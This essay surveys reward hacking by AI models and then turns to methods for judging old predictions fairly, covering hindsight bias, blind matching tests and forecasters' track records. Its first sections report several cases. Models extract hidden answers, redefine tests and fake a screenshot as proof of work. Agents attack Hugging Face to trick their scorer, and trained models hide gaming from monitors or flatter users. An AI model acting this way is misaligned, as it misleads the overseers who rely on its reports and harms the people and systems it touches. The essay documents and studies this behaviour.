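The comparison with older cases is imperfect because o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, whereas the boat was rewarded for every target it hit. According to METR, o3 had learned in training that this sort of behavior was rewarded, and it kept doing it in similar settings. People who took the same tests were paid for good scores, and METR knows of only one who gamed the tests the way o3 did, but they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

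### Results from 2026

Gaming can also make it hard to measure a model's capabilities. METR normally reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR bases this estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same supporting software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

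| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Other test results and the general trend led it to think the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the largest figure hard to believe. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

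Other figures from 2026 are high but less certain. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, trying to game its score in about 80 per cent of attempts at tasks in an early version of one test. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair real programs. The reviewing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful repairs came from retrieving a known solution, and the figure depends on that judgement being right. Rogero works for an institute whose founder has warned about these failures for two decades, so Rogero's review is likely to emphasise bad cases, although it includes some evidence on the other side.

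The tests in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave a lower figure. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter article about the study, says that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that it had finished the task.

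The most serious incident took place outside a test environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the most common goal in their recorded reasoning was to learn how their test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

### What gaming in training does to other behaviour

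In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to game their tasks during training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to do so drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

If this holds up, gaming a score can do harm beyond the task itself. A developer who checked only the casual conversations would have thought the problem was solved. But Anthropic first used prompts or specially written documents to tell the models about ways to game tasks, then trained them on coding tasks that allowed it, so the study doesn't establish how often ordinary training leads to sabotage.

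### Optimising for approval

When people score a machine, it can raise its score by changing what they see or how they feel. In a 2017 experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The ratings were a proxy for helpfulness, and people often like answers that flatter them. This is a plausible case of optimised approval that reached the public, but OpenAI changed several things at once,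 and the explanation comes from OpenAI itself.

A stranger case came to light in 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Rogero reports OpenAI's explanation that a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on those answers, and the habit grew. The habit was harmless, but it is a clear example of a score that reinforces itself, one of the problems on the 2016 list.

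### How often systems did what people meant

Most recorded runs contain no detected gaming. METR detected none in more than 99 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, and severe cases also seem rare in real use. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of people's coding sessions for models that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, but Rogero reports that it classed fewer than 2 per cent of the transcripts as severe. None of these figures directly measures how often a system does what its user evidently wants, because an honest attempt can still fail.

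It is also unclear whether gaming becomes more common as models improve, as the forecasts of 2016 and 2020 suggested. Rogero cites three comparisons. Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed more, except for OpenAI's. The ImpossibleBench paper found the same, except for Anthropic's models. The SpecBench paper found that more capable models gamed less. There is better support for the narrower claim that methods of gaming have become more elaborate.

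Some fixes have partly worked. Rogero writes that researchers generally agree that making tests harder to exploit reduces gaming, although models may look for other exploits. When the Qwen team blocked certain commands that led to known solutions, its agents tried other commands. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming is riskier, because some models trained this way kept gaming but stopped mentioning it in their written reasoning, much as Ofria's digital organisms slowed down only while he was testing them. METR therefore recommends fixing the scoring function when a monitor finds an exploit, instead of penalising the model.

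Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that gaming the score is acceptable. A model that then games the score is following instructions instead of defying them, and the wider bad behaviour is less likely to develop. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that nobody fully understands why it works.

The worst predicted outcomes have not occurred. No machine has won a war on points by destroying its own side, and none has turned a planet into paperclips. Nor has anyone reported a machine that set its own reward to the maximum and then fought off people who might lower it, as Ring and Orseau's argument suggested one might. In 2025 METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign", mainly because the models did it openly and their programs failed in obvious ways. That description is out of date since the attack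 on Hugging Face. But Secure AI Now reports that METR's 2026 study did not conclude that the agents had coherent long-term goals. Most of the catastrophic predictions were about machines far more powerful than any that exist, so the absence of these outcomes does not refute those predictions.

### Outcomes by mechanism

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and on what it did to avoid detection. Neither scale suits the boat, which could not have known it was doing anything wrong. The severity column below therefore describes the consequences for people.

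| Mechanism | Main cases | Severity so far | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | The flipped block, the circling boat, five of Pan's nine settings | Low; failed tasks in games and laboratories | Strong that it happens, but no rate for scores written in good faith |
| Faulty environment | The sliding robot, GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden answers | Moderate; tests overstate what models can do | Strong for METR's examples; rates vary with the task and the method of detection |
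| Reward tampering | o3's redefined equality test, attempts to manipulate the scorer in the Hugging Face incident | Low in most tests, high in the Hugging Face incident | Strong that models interfere with scorers; in METR's 2025 tests, the score was not a training reward |
| Optimised approval | The hovering hand, the GPT-4o update, the curves of Gao and colleagues | Moderate; flattery reached the public | Strong for the curves, though a model stood in for people; moderate for GPT-4o, which depends on OpenAI's explanation |

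## Matching passages to outcomes without hindsight

The person who decides whether the completed claim sheet matches the completed table of outcomes already knows what happened. Psychologists have studied for fifty years how such knowledge distorts judgement.

### Readers who knew how the war ended

Baruch Fischhoff ran the standard experiment with students in Israel. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, they read about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the war ended. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had really happened, so three of them received false information. In one version of the experiment, with 20 students in each group, the average answers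 were:

| Outcome | Rating by students who knew no outcome | Rating by students who thought this one had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. The rating rose every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether or not the outcome was true.

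The outcome students believed also affected how relevant they found the evidence. One sentence in the Gurkha text said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who knew no outcome gave it 4.28, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Someone looking through an old book for predictions faces the same problem, because a sentence may stand out only to a reader who knows what came later.

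In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their ratings were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and overestimated them by 8.7 points.

Hindsight can distort a judgement of foresight in opposite directions. It makes a vague passage look like a clear prediction, which gives the author too much credit. It also makes the outcome look as if everyone at the time expected it, so the author gets too little credit for predicting it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

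### Remembered predictions

People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and 15 possible outcomes of his visit to the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and several months after each visit, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

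For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The proportion was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after several months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 per cent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

The students had met some large surprises. They believed that about 10 per cent of the events they had given no chance of happening had happened. But the answers they remembered giving implied almost no surprises. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence cites this experiment in a discussion of how analysts judge their past estimates, and observes that analysts rarely seem very surprised by events.

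An author's later account of what he expected is therefore poor evidence, even if he is honest. This applies to Soares's recollection of which problem was hard and to Fredkin's recollection of the talk about tanks.

### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of 0 to 27 per cent of people, depending on the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and reported d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome rates it higher than about 65 per cent of those who don't.

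These results are closer than they look, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. Both reviews also found unusually large effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Old passages about machines are more like the case histories, for which Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of such attempts, lists a 2021 success with 890 people and a d of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025) also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found a d of only 0.12 with all comparisons pooled. The two failures may not be independent, because both looked for a link with depressive symptoms and their summaries report the main result in almost the same words. The successful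 team also repeated a 1977 experiment in which people judged how predictable scientific findings were. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists that replication with 608 people and a d of 0.40.

The bias is therefore probably real but moderate. It could determine whether a reader counts a borderline passage as a match, but it would rarely make an irrelevant passage look like a convincing prediction.

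### Which remedies worked

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes a study in which people judged whether a city had been negligent over a flood. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent, and telling people to avoid hindsight only reduced this to 56 per cent.

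Asking people why things might have turned out differently works better. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told most of them which one was correct. Some also had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be true. According to Roese and Vohs (2012) in their review, *Hindsight Bias*, writing down reasons reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. They call the method consistently effective if people consider no more than two or three alternatives. Someone who struggles to think of ten may conclude that the real outcome was inevitable.

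Guilbault and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically, that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find smaller effects. But they averaged across different remedies, so they could have missed one that works.

Expertise doesn't always protect against hindsight bias either. Roese and Vohs think it helps where people get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. People judging 1960s predictions about AI get almost no such feedback.

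Before comparing Wiener's 1964 claim with the record, a reader should write down two or three other outcomes that were possible in 1964. Designers might have found adequate scores easy to write. Programs might have remained too weak to find the loopholes. Machines that learned from human text might have avoided any plan that people would obviously hate.

### Three ways to force a match

One common matching error to look for is stretching a metaphor. A reader today might match the genie in Wiener's 1949 draft to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, because both involve something getting out. But the agents were trying to learn how their scorer worked, and Wiener doesn't mention scores in the draft. The reader should compare the outcome with the literal claim on the sheet, where the entry for the mechanism is blank.

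Another error is to read the passage first and then look for an outcome that fits it. Wiener's overproducing bottle factory, for example, resembles both the boat that kept collecting points and the chatbot that kept mentioning goblins. If a vague passage has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to fit any one recorded outcome, and there are 30 independent outcomes to choose from, the chance that it seems to fit at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent.

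Quoting only part of a text can also distort how much foresight it shows. Hibbard looks naive if people quote only the proposal in his 2001 column, and he seems to have foreseen the whole problem if they quote only its warnings, so both parts should be recorded together. Similarly, Wiener's 1964 sentence looks like a much wilder prediction when people omit its exception for a definition of victory that includes survival.

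### A blind matching test

A test can prevent most of these errors if the people who judge the matches do not know what the organisers hope to find. It would work like this:

- One person selects whole paragraphs using a rule fixed in advance, such as every paragraph in a given book about a machine's goal.
- The same person removes names, dates and anything else that identifies the author.
- Somebody who has not seen the passages writes short descriptions of the outcomes, all in the same style.
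- The organisers add decoys, which are passages from the same period that concern other predictions, and invented outcomes that sound equally plausible.
- They write down what counts as a match before anyone starts. For example, the mechanism and the conditions must agree, and a shared subject is not enough.
- At least two raters work separately, without knowing which items are decoys.

Removing the clues can change a passage's meaning. Changing "checkers program" to "game-playing program" is harmless, but changing "purpose" to "reward signal" would credit Wiener with a more modern idea than he had. Doubtful cases should be judged on the original wording.

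The decoys, which are passages about something else, measure how easily raters find matches. If raters find a suitable outcome for 12 of 20 genuine passages and 11 of 20 decoys, the genuine passages have hardly done better than the decoys.

The organisers should also report how far the raters agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of judgements on which two raters agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose they judge 40 pairs, each calls 10 of them a match, and they agree on 34. Then pₒ is 0.85. By chance they would both say "match" with probability 0.25² and both say "no match" with probability 0.75², so pₑ is 0.625 and κ is 0.6. This is much less impressive than 85 per cent agreement sounds. And even perfect agreement would not prove the raters right, because people who share the same hindsight will tend to make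 the same mistakes.

### What seven correct matches would show

The simplest version of the test has no decoys. A rater receives 20 passages and 20 outcomes and has to pair them one to one. A rater who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance with each passage, so the expected number of correct matches is 20 × 1/20, or one. The chance of exactly k correct matches is very close to

1/(e × k!),

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. This gives 36.8 per cent for none, 36.8 for one, 18.4 for two and 6.1 for three. What remains, for four or more, is 1.9 per cent. The chance of seven or more is about 1 in 12,000.

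A rater who scores seven is almost certainly not guessing, but beating chance is a very low standard. Suppose that five passages and their outcomes concern games, five concern robots, five concern war and five concern people's approval. A rater who sorts them by subject and then guesses within each group will get four right on average, one in each group.

| Result | Rater who guesses | Rater who recognises only the subject |
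|---|---|---|
| Average number correct | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of four or more | 1.9% | 57% |
| Chance of seven or more | 0.008% | 11% |

Seven correct matches would therefore be weak evidence of anything beyond a shared subject. The organisers can fix this by using passages and outcomes that all concern the same subject, so the rater has to match them by mechanism.

The answer key is also made with hindsight, either by the organisers or by admirers who have claimed that a certain passage predicted a certain event. A high score means that a fresh reader can recover the links in the key, not that the authors had good reasons for their claims or that the claims were surprising at the time. If every passage said that games have loopholes and every outcome was a loophole in a game, the matches might all be fair and the passages still deserve little credit.

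Adding raters has limited value. If ten people make the same seven matches, those seven passages are probably easy to match, so the results should not count as ten separate tests.

### Raters who already know the outcomes

Removing names and dates hides who wrote a passage, but raters still know what has happened in AI over the last ten years. Anyone who follows the field has heard of the boat that went in circles and will recognise it in any accurate description. Such a rater can tell the real outcomes from the ones the organisers invented, so the invented ones no longer work as decoys.

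Fischhoff had the same difficulty choosing his events. They had to be familiar enough for students to give intelligent answers, but obscure enough that nobody would know what had happened. The organisers can likewise prefer little-known cases and recruit careful readers from outside the field. They can also ask each rater afterwards which outcomes he recognised, and analyse those separately.

The organisers could also use false outcomes, as Fischhoff did. Researchers still disagree about whether more capable models game their scores more often, so few raters will be sure of the answer. The organisers could tell half of them that gaming has increased with capability and the other half that it has decreased, then ask both how well an old passage predicted this. If both halves give the passage high marks, it fits either result and deserves no credit for predicting the true one. Wiener's "possible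 defiance of our wishes" would probably get high marks from both. The organisers would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards.

### Language models that stop at a date

Another approach is to use language models trained only on text from before a chosen date, which researchers have begun to build. A model trained only on text up to April 1960 would have no data about reward hacking or Wiener's article in *Science*, which appeared that May. Researchers could use it to estimate how likely the article's claims would have seemed before publication.

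The model's training data has to end before the passage was written, as well as before the outcome. Text up to 2012 would contain nothing about the circling boat, but it might include the work of Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Hibbard, so the predictions of a model trained on it could already reflect their contributions.

Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1960 closely resembles Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore an outcome they knew and mostly failed. A language model might do better, but this needs testing.

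Even a model with a strict cut-off can learn about later events if later text gets into its training material. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on wishes, for example, now includes his note from 2024, and sorting the essay by its original date would let the note through. Even if only 1 document in 100,000 has the wrong date, a collection of 10 million contains 100 misdated documents. Famous texts, which people most want to test, are especially likely to be affected, since publishers reprint them and editors add introductions saying the author was right.

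Later knowledge can also enter after the main training. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on sample conversations, and if people today write those samples, the model may learn their assumptions too.

Researchers can check for leaks using facts that nobody could have worked out in advance, such as the name of a later election winner or the date of an earthquake. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so they can compare the probabilities of true sentences about these facts with those of equally plausible false ones. If the true ones consistently get higher probabilities, the training material probably includes later text. If they don't, later text about something else may still have leaked in, so researchers should also search the training material for the particular outcomes they plan to use.

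A clean model would still be an imperfect substitute for an informed person of the time, because its training text would include what people published but not what programmers told each other. An early cut-off also leaves less text to train on, so the model may give a claim a low probability because it can't interpret the claim. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on events shortly before its cut-off, where they know what informed people expected. If its estimates are poor there, they have little reason to trust its estimates for Wiener's claims.

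## Counting the predictions that failed

A reasonably good match between an old passage and a later event means little until we know how many passages it was picked from. Suppose writers published 500 warnings about machines before 2013, and each had a 2 per cent chance of seeming to fit some later result by luck alone. On average, 10 would fit. Anyone who collected those 10 and left out the other 490 would make the writers seem much better at prediction than they were.

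If the warnings are independent, 20 or more of them will fit by luck only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so 20 matches would suggest that some authors had foresight. But writers copy each other. If the 500 are 50 different warnings, each made by ten people, the matches come ten at a time, and the chance of 20 or more rises to 26 per cent.

The 500 warnings are the reference set. Someone has to decide which claims belong in it, preferably before checking which came true. One workable rule is to include every claim about future machines in an author's published non-fiction. Counting only the claims people still quote will miss most of the failures, because editors seldom reprint failed predictions.

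### Wiener's record

Besides his well-known warning about literal goals, Wiener made forecasts about jobs, memory and chess. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, attributed two of them to Wiener's 1952 paper. Two more come from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where Wiener estimated that the new automatic tools would take ten to twenty years to come into their own and called it "perfectly clear" that they would cause unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. Most of the others come from his 1960 article and his 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report.

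| Forecast | Year | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers will always be severely limited by their "spatial inferiority" to the brain | 1952 | False | By 1981 engineers expected to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square |
| Storing and processing information is beyond computers | 1952 | False | These became their main uses |
| Automatic factories will come into their own in 10 to 20 years | 1954 or earlier | False | Samuel wrote in 1981 that the automatic factory was "still not fully realized" |
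| Automation will cause worse unemployment than the 1930s | 1954 or earlier | False | US unemployment stayed below 8 per cent until 1974, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933 |
| For a long time, the brain will remain better than machines at some level | 1960 | True | This held for decades |
| Machines will take a lot more jobs from people | 1964 | Undecided | True of many occupations, but total employment kept growing |
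| Machines will beat their makers at chess, as they had at checkers | 1964 | True | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Machine learning will go much further | 1964 | True | It did |
| Computers will do bookkeeping and sell tickets much better than people | 1964 | True | They do |
| Computer memories made of substances like genes will be in technical use within "the next decade or so" | 1964 | False | Computers of the 1970s used magnetic cores and silicon chips |
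| A machine set to win a war game will sacrifice whatever the definition of victory omits | 1964 | Undecided | There is no public record of a proper test |

That makes four true, five false and two undecided, so Wiener was right in 44 per cent of the cases we can settle. This figure depends heavily on which predictions we count. His predictions about bookkeeping and the progress of machine learning were very safe, and without them he was right in two cases out of seven. The two failures from 1952 depend on a critic's paraphrase, and Wiener's own wording may have been more careful. If we leave out only those two, he was right in four cases out of seven. A full count would also have to include his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. He later wrote that he had made "a considerable number of predictions" in it.

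Both forecasts with dates failed, although Wiener called the one about memory a "hunch" and said the necessary research had scarcely begun. He erred in both directions. In 1952 he expected too little of computers, but he also expected factories to become automatic too soon.

Wiener's friends predicted dates more accurately. In 1960 they allowed 10 to 25 years for a program to reach master level at chess, and Belle did so in 1983. Wiener made no forecast of his own, so he gets neither credit nor blame. An author can keep a clean record by avoiding risky forecasts, which is another reason to look at how difficult the successful predictions were.

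### Samuel's verdict

In a file of comments dated 3 March 1981, Samuel writes that Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

This was reasonable to say about jobs and war in 1981, since automation had not caused another depression and no machine had started a nuclear war. But evidence about badly specified goals already existed, some of it at Stanford, where Samuel was working. Lenat's Eurisko won its first tournament four months later, and by then it had probably produced H59, the heuristic that assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat did not publish this until 1983, so Samuel can hardly be blamed for missing it.

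A reader in 2012 could have added the falling creatures and the vibrating soccer robot, and a reader today could also add the agents that attacked Hugging Face while trying to learn how to trick their scorer. None of this supports Wiener's forecast about unemployment, which looks as wrong now as it did in 1981. Each claim should therefore get its own verdict, with the year of that verdict. Samuel judged all of Wiener's fears together, only 17 years after Wiener's death. He described the automatic factory as "still" not fully realised, which suggests that it might yet arrive, but he did not allow that the fears might also come true later.

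### How other forecasters did

We need other people's records to tell whether 44 per cent is good. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned one of the larger comparisons from Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

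In about eight weeks, Leech and Yagudin collected 475 files covering roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction, searched them for predictions, and hired contractors to help score what they found. They rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. They also offered $5 for every error that readers found in their spreadsheet. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

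| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that we would have conquered it. One of those predictions was sure to be right, so a scorer has to record both.

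The success rate depends on which predictions we count. Asimov was right 44 per cent of the time overall, but 83 per cent of the time on difficult predictions about technology that gave a definite date. In that group, he got five right and one wrong, and the percentage excludes four more that were ambiguous.

The difficulty ratings are also less reliable because the scorers already knew what had happened. Hindsight makes correct predictions look obvious and failed ones outlandish, so the scorers may have rated some successes too low in difficulty and some failures too high. That would understate the writers' success on difficult predictions, and may partly explain Heinlein's one in 17.

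Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as a thoughtful person might at something they tried casually, though he admits he has no benchmark for this. He also has an interest in the answer, because he argues that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics reply that nobody can foresee such things.

### What counts as a success

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much higher figure. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 judgements on a scale from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing answer, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. In a later summary, *How accurate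 is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined. Forecasts about collecting and processing information differed significantly in accuracy from forecasts about physical effects.

Their rules help explain the high figure. They dropped statements too vague to assess, and they counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, put it on sale, or used it in the field, even experimentally. They also removed caveats, so a sentence saying that technology X might be possible by 2020 if research went well became a statement that X would be available by 2020. This made the prediction possible to test, but its author was then marked right or wrong on a more confident claim than he had made.

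An earlier study of technology forecasts, by Fye and colleagues, found that only 14 per cent of those looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti mention this result, but Fye's rule was much stricter than theirs. The event had to occur within a margin either side of the forecast year, equal to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. Suppose somebody predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and engineers finished it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would call this a success, but under Fye's rule the forecast would fail for being too pessimistic, because the weapon arrived 15 years early and the margin would be about seven.

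### Forecasts about AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, so most of them had to be badly wrong. Among the experts, 21 of 62 expected AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that researchers predict AI for the end of their own lives, so that it can save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they tested fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

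The study has strong evidence that the predictions disagreed, but weaker evidence that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts. The second claim rests mainly on how the charts look, and groups this small could look alike by chance even if the true shares differed by 15 percentage points. Reducing every prediction to one year, so that "between 2010 and 2060" becomes 2035, also hides how sure the predictor was. Because almost none of the predictions had come true or could yet have done so, the study measures consistency much better than accuracy.

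In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases, including Omohundro's paper on AI drives. Famous cases are useful for testing arguments, but they can't show how often predictions fail.

Forecasters are easier to score when they write down specific claims in advance. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario describing the development of superintelligence in dated steps. In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its claims about 2025. They found that progress on the things they could measure was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the other claims were roughly on schedule. At that pace, something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months.

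The scenario's authors deserve credit for publishing claims that could fail and then reporting that some of them had. But they graded themselves, and one year is only long enough to test the least dramatic part of the scenario. They also had to choose which measures to average into a single pace. A scenario describes one possible path, so a wrong detail counts against it less than it would against a forecast. Some of the authors had thought a later date was more likely than the one they depicted.

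The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking for probabilities. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They often had to choose between the status quo continuing and a change in either direction. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended existing trends.

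In Tetlock's results, experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one, a difference the average doesn't show. Most of his questions concerned events a few years away, whereas Wiener's argument about goals described how a kind of machine would work. Failure to predict elections is only weak evidence about arguments like Wiener's.

### The Brier score

Tetlock could also check whether his experts were too confident, which a count of right and wrong answers can't show. The usual tool is the Brier score, the average of

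(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Here are two forecasts:

- 90 per cent, and it happened: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 70 per cent, and it did not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The average is 0.25. This forecaster would have scored the same by saying 50 per cent both times.

Lower scores are better, and you get the lowest expected score by stating the probability you believe. Suppose you correctly believe that something has a 70 per cent chance of happening. Your expected score is 0.21 if you say 70 per cent, 0.25 if you say 50 per cent, and 0.30 if you say you are certain it will happen.

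Scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions. If 10 out of 500 warnings come true, somebody who gave each a 2 per cent chance scores about 0.02, while somebody who gave each a 90 per cent chance scores 0.79. The first score looks excellent, but it requires no idea which 10 warnings will come true.

Most older authors gave no probabilities, so a scorer has to supply them or do without. The probabilities a scorer supplies can greatly change the result, as with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not Norbert Wiener). Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, calls it one of the most famous products of professional futurism. According to Karnofsky, a 2002 paper judged about 45 per cent of the book's forecasts accurate, and Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read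 them as 90 to 95 per cent sure. At 95 per cent, their Brier score would be about 0.50, where lower is better. If they had meant only that each development was as likely as not, the same forecasts would score 0.25.

Karnofsky prefers not to guess how confident forecasters were. He suspects that earlier norms discouraged writers from stating their uncertainty, and he thinks making good predictions is a different skill from knowing how good they are. A scorer who does want to estimate confidence should assign probabilities to words before checking the outcomes, and report how the result changes with different assignments. If "perfectly clear" means 95 per cent, Norbert Wiener's forecast about unemployment scores 0.90, which is terrible. If it means 80 per cent, the score is 0.64. The scorer should not assign a number to Wiener's "may".

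One can also compare an author's predictions with a simple rule that needs no probabilities, such as "nothing much will change". That rule would have been more accurate than Wiener on unemployment but less accurate on chess.

### Excuses for failed predictions

Forecasters who turn out to be wrong often say that the event hasn't happened yet. This is fair if they gave no date, or if the conditions they described have not arrived. In 1964 Asimov expected large solar power stations in deserts. They were slow to come, but Scientific American noted in its review of his predictions that people were finally building them. Wiener's prediction of unemployment can't be defended this way, because he gave the new tools ten to twenty years to take hold.

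An author who gave no date should get less credit if the event happens, because the prediction had more time to come true. Something with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 70 per cent chance of happening within 60 years. And if the author never says when he would give up on the prediction, no amount of waiting can count against him.

Scientific American made a related excuse for Asimov, saying that some of his hopes failed because people lacked the will, not because the technology was impossible. That would defend a forecast about what engineers could build. But Asimov also predicted what people would do, such as campaign worldwide for birth control, and he was wrong about that.

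Another excuse is that the event almost happened. In a 1998 paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right", Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed were more willing to believe that history had nearly gone the other way than experts whose predictions had come true. Anyone who gives partial credit for near misses should therefore also give less credit for predictions that only just came true.

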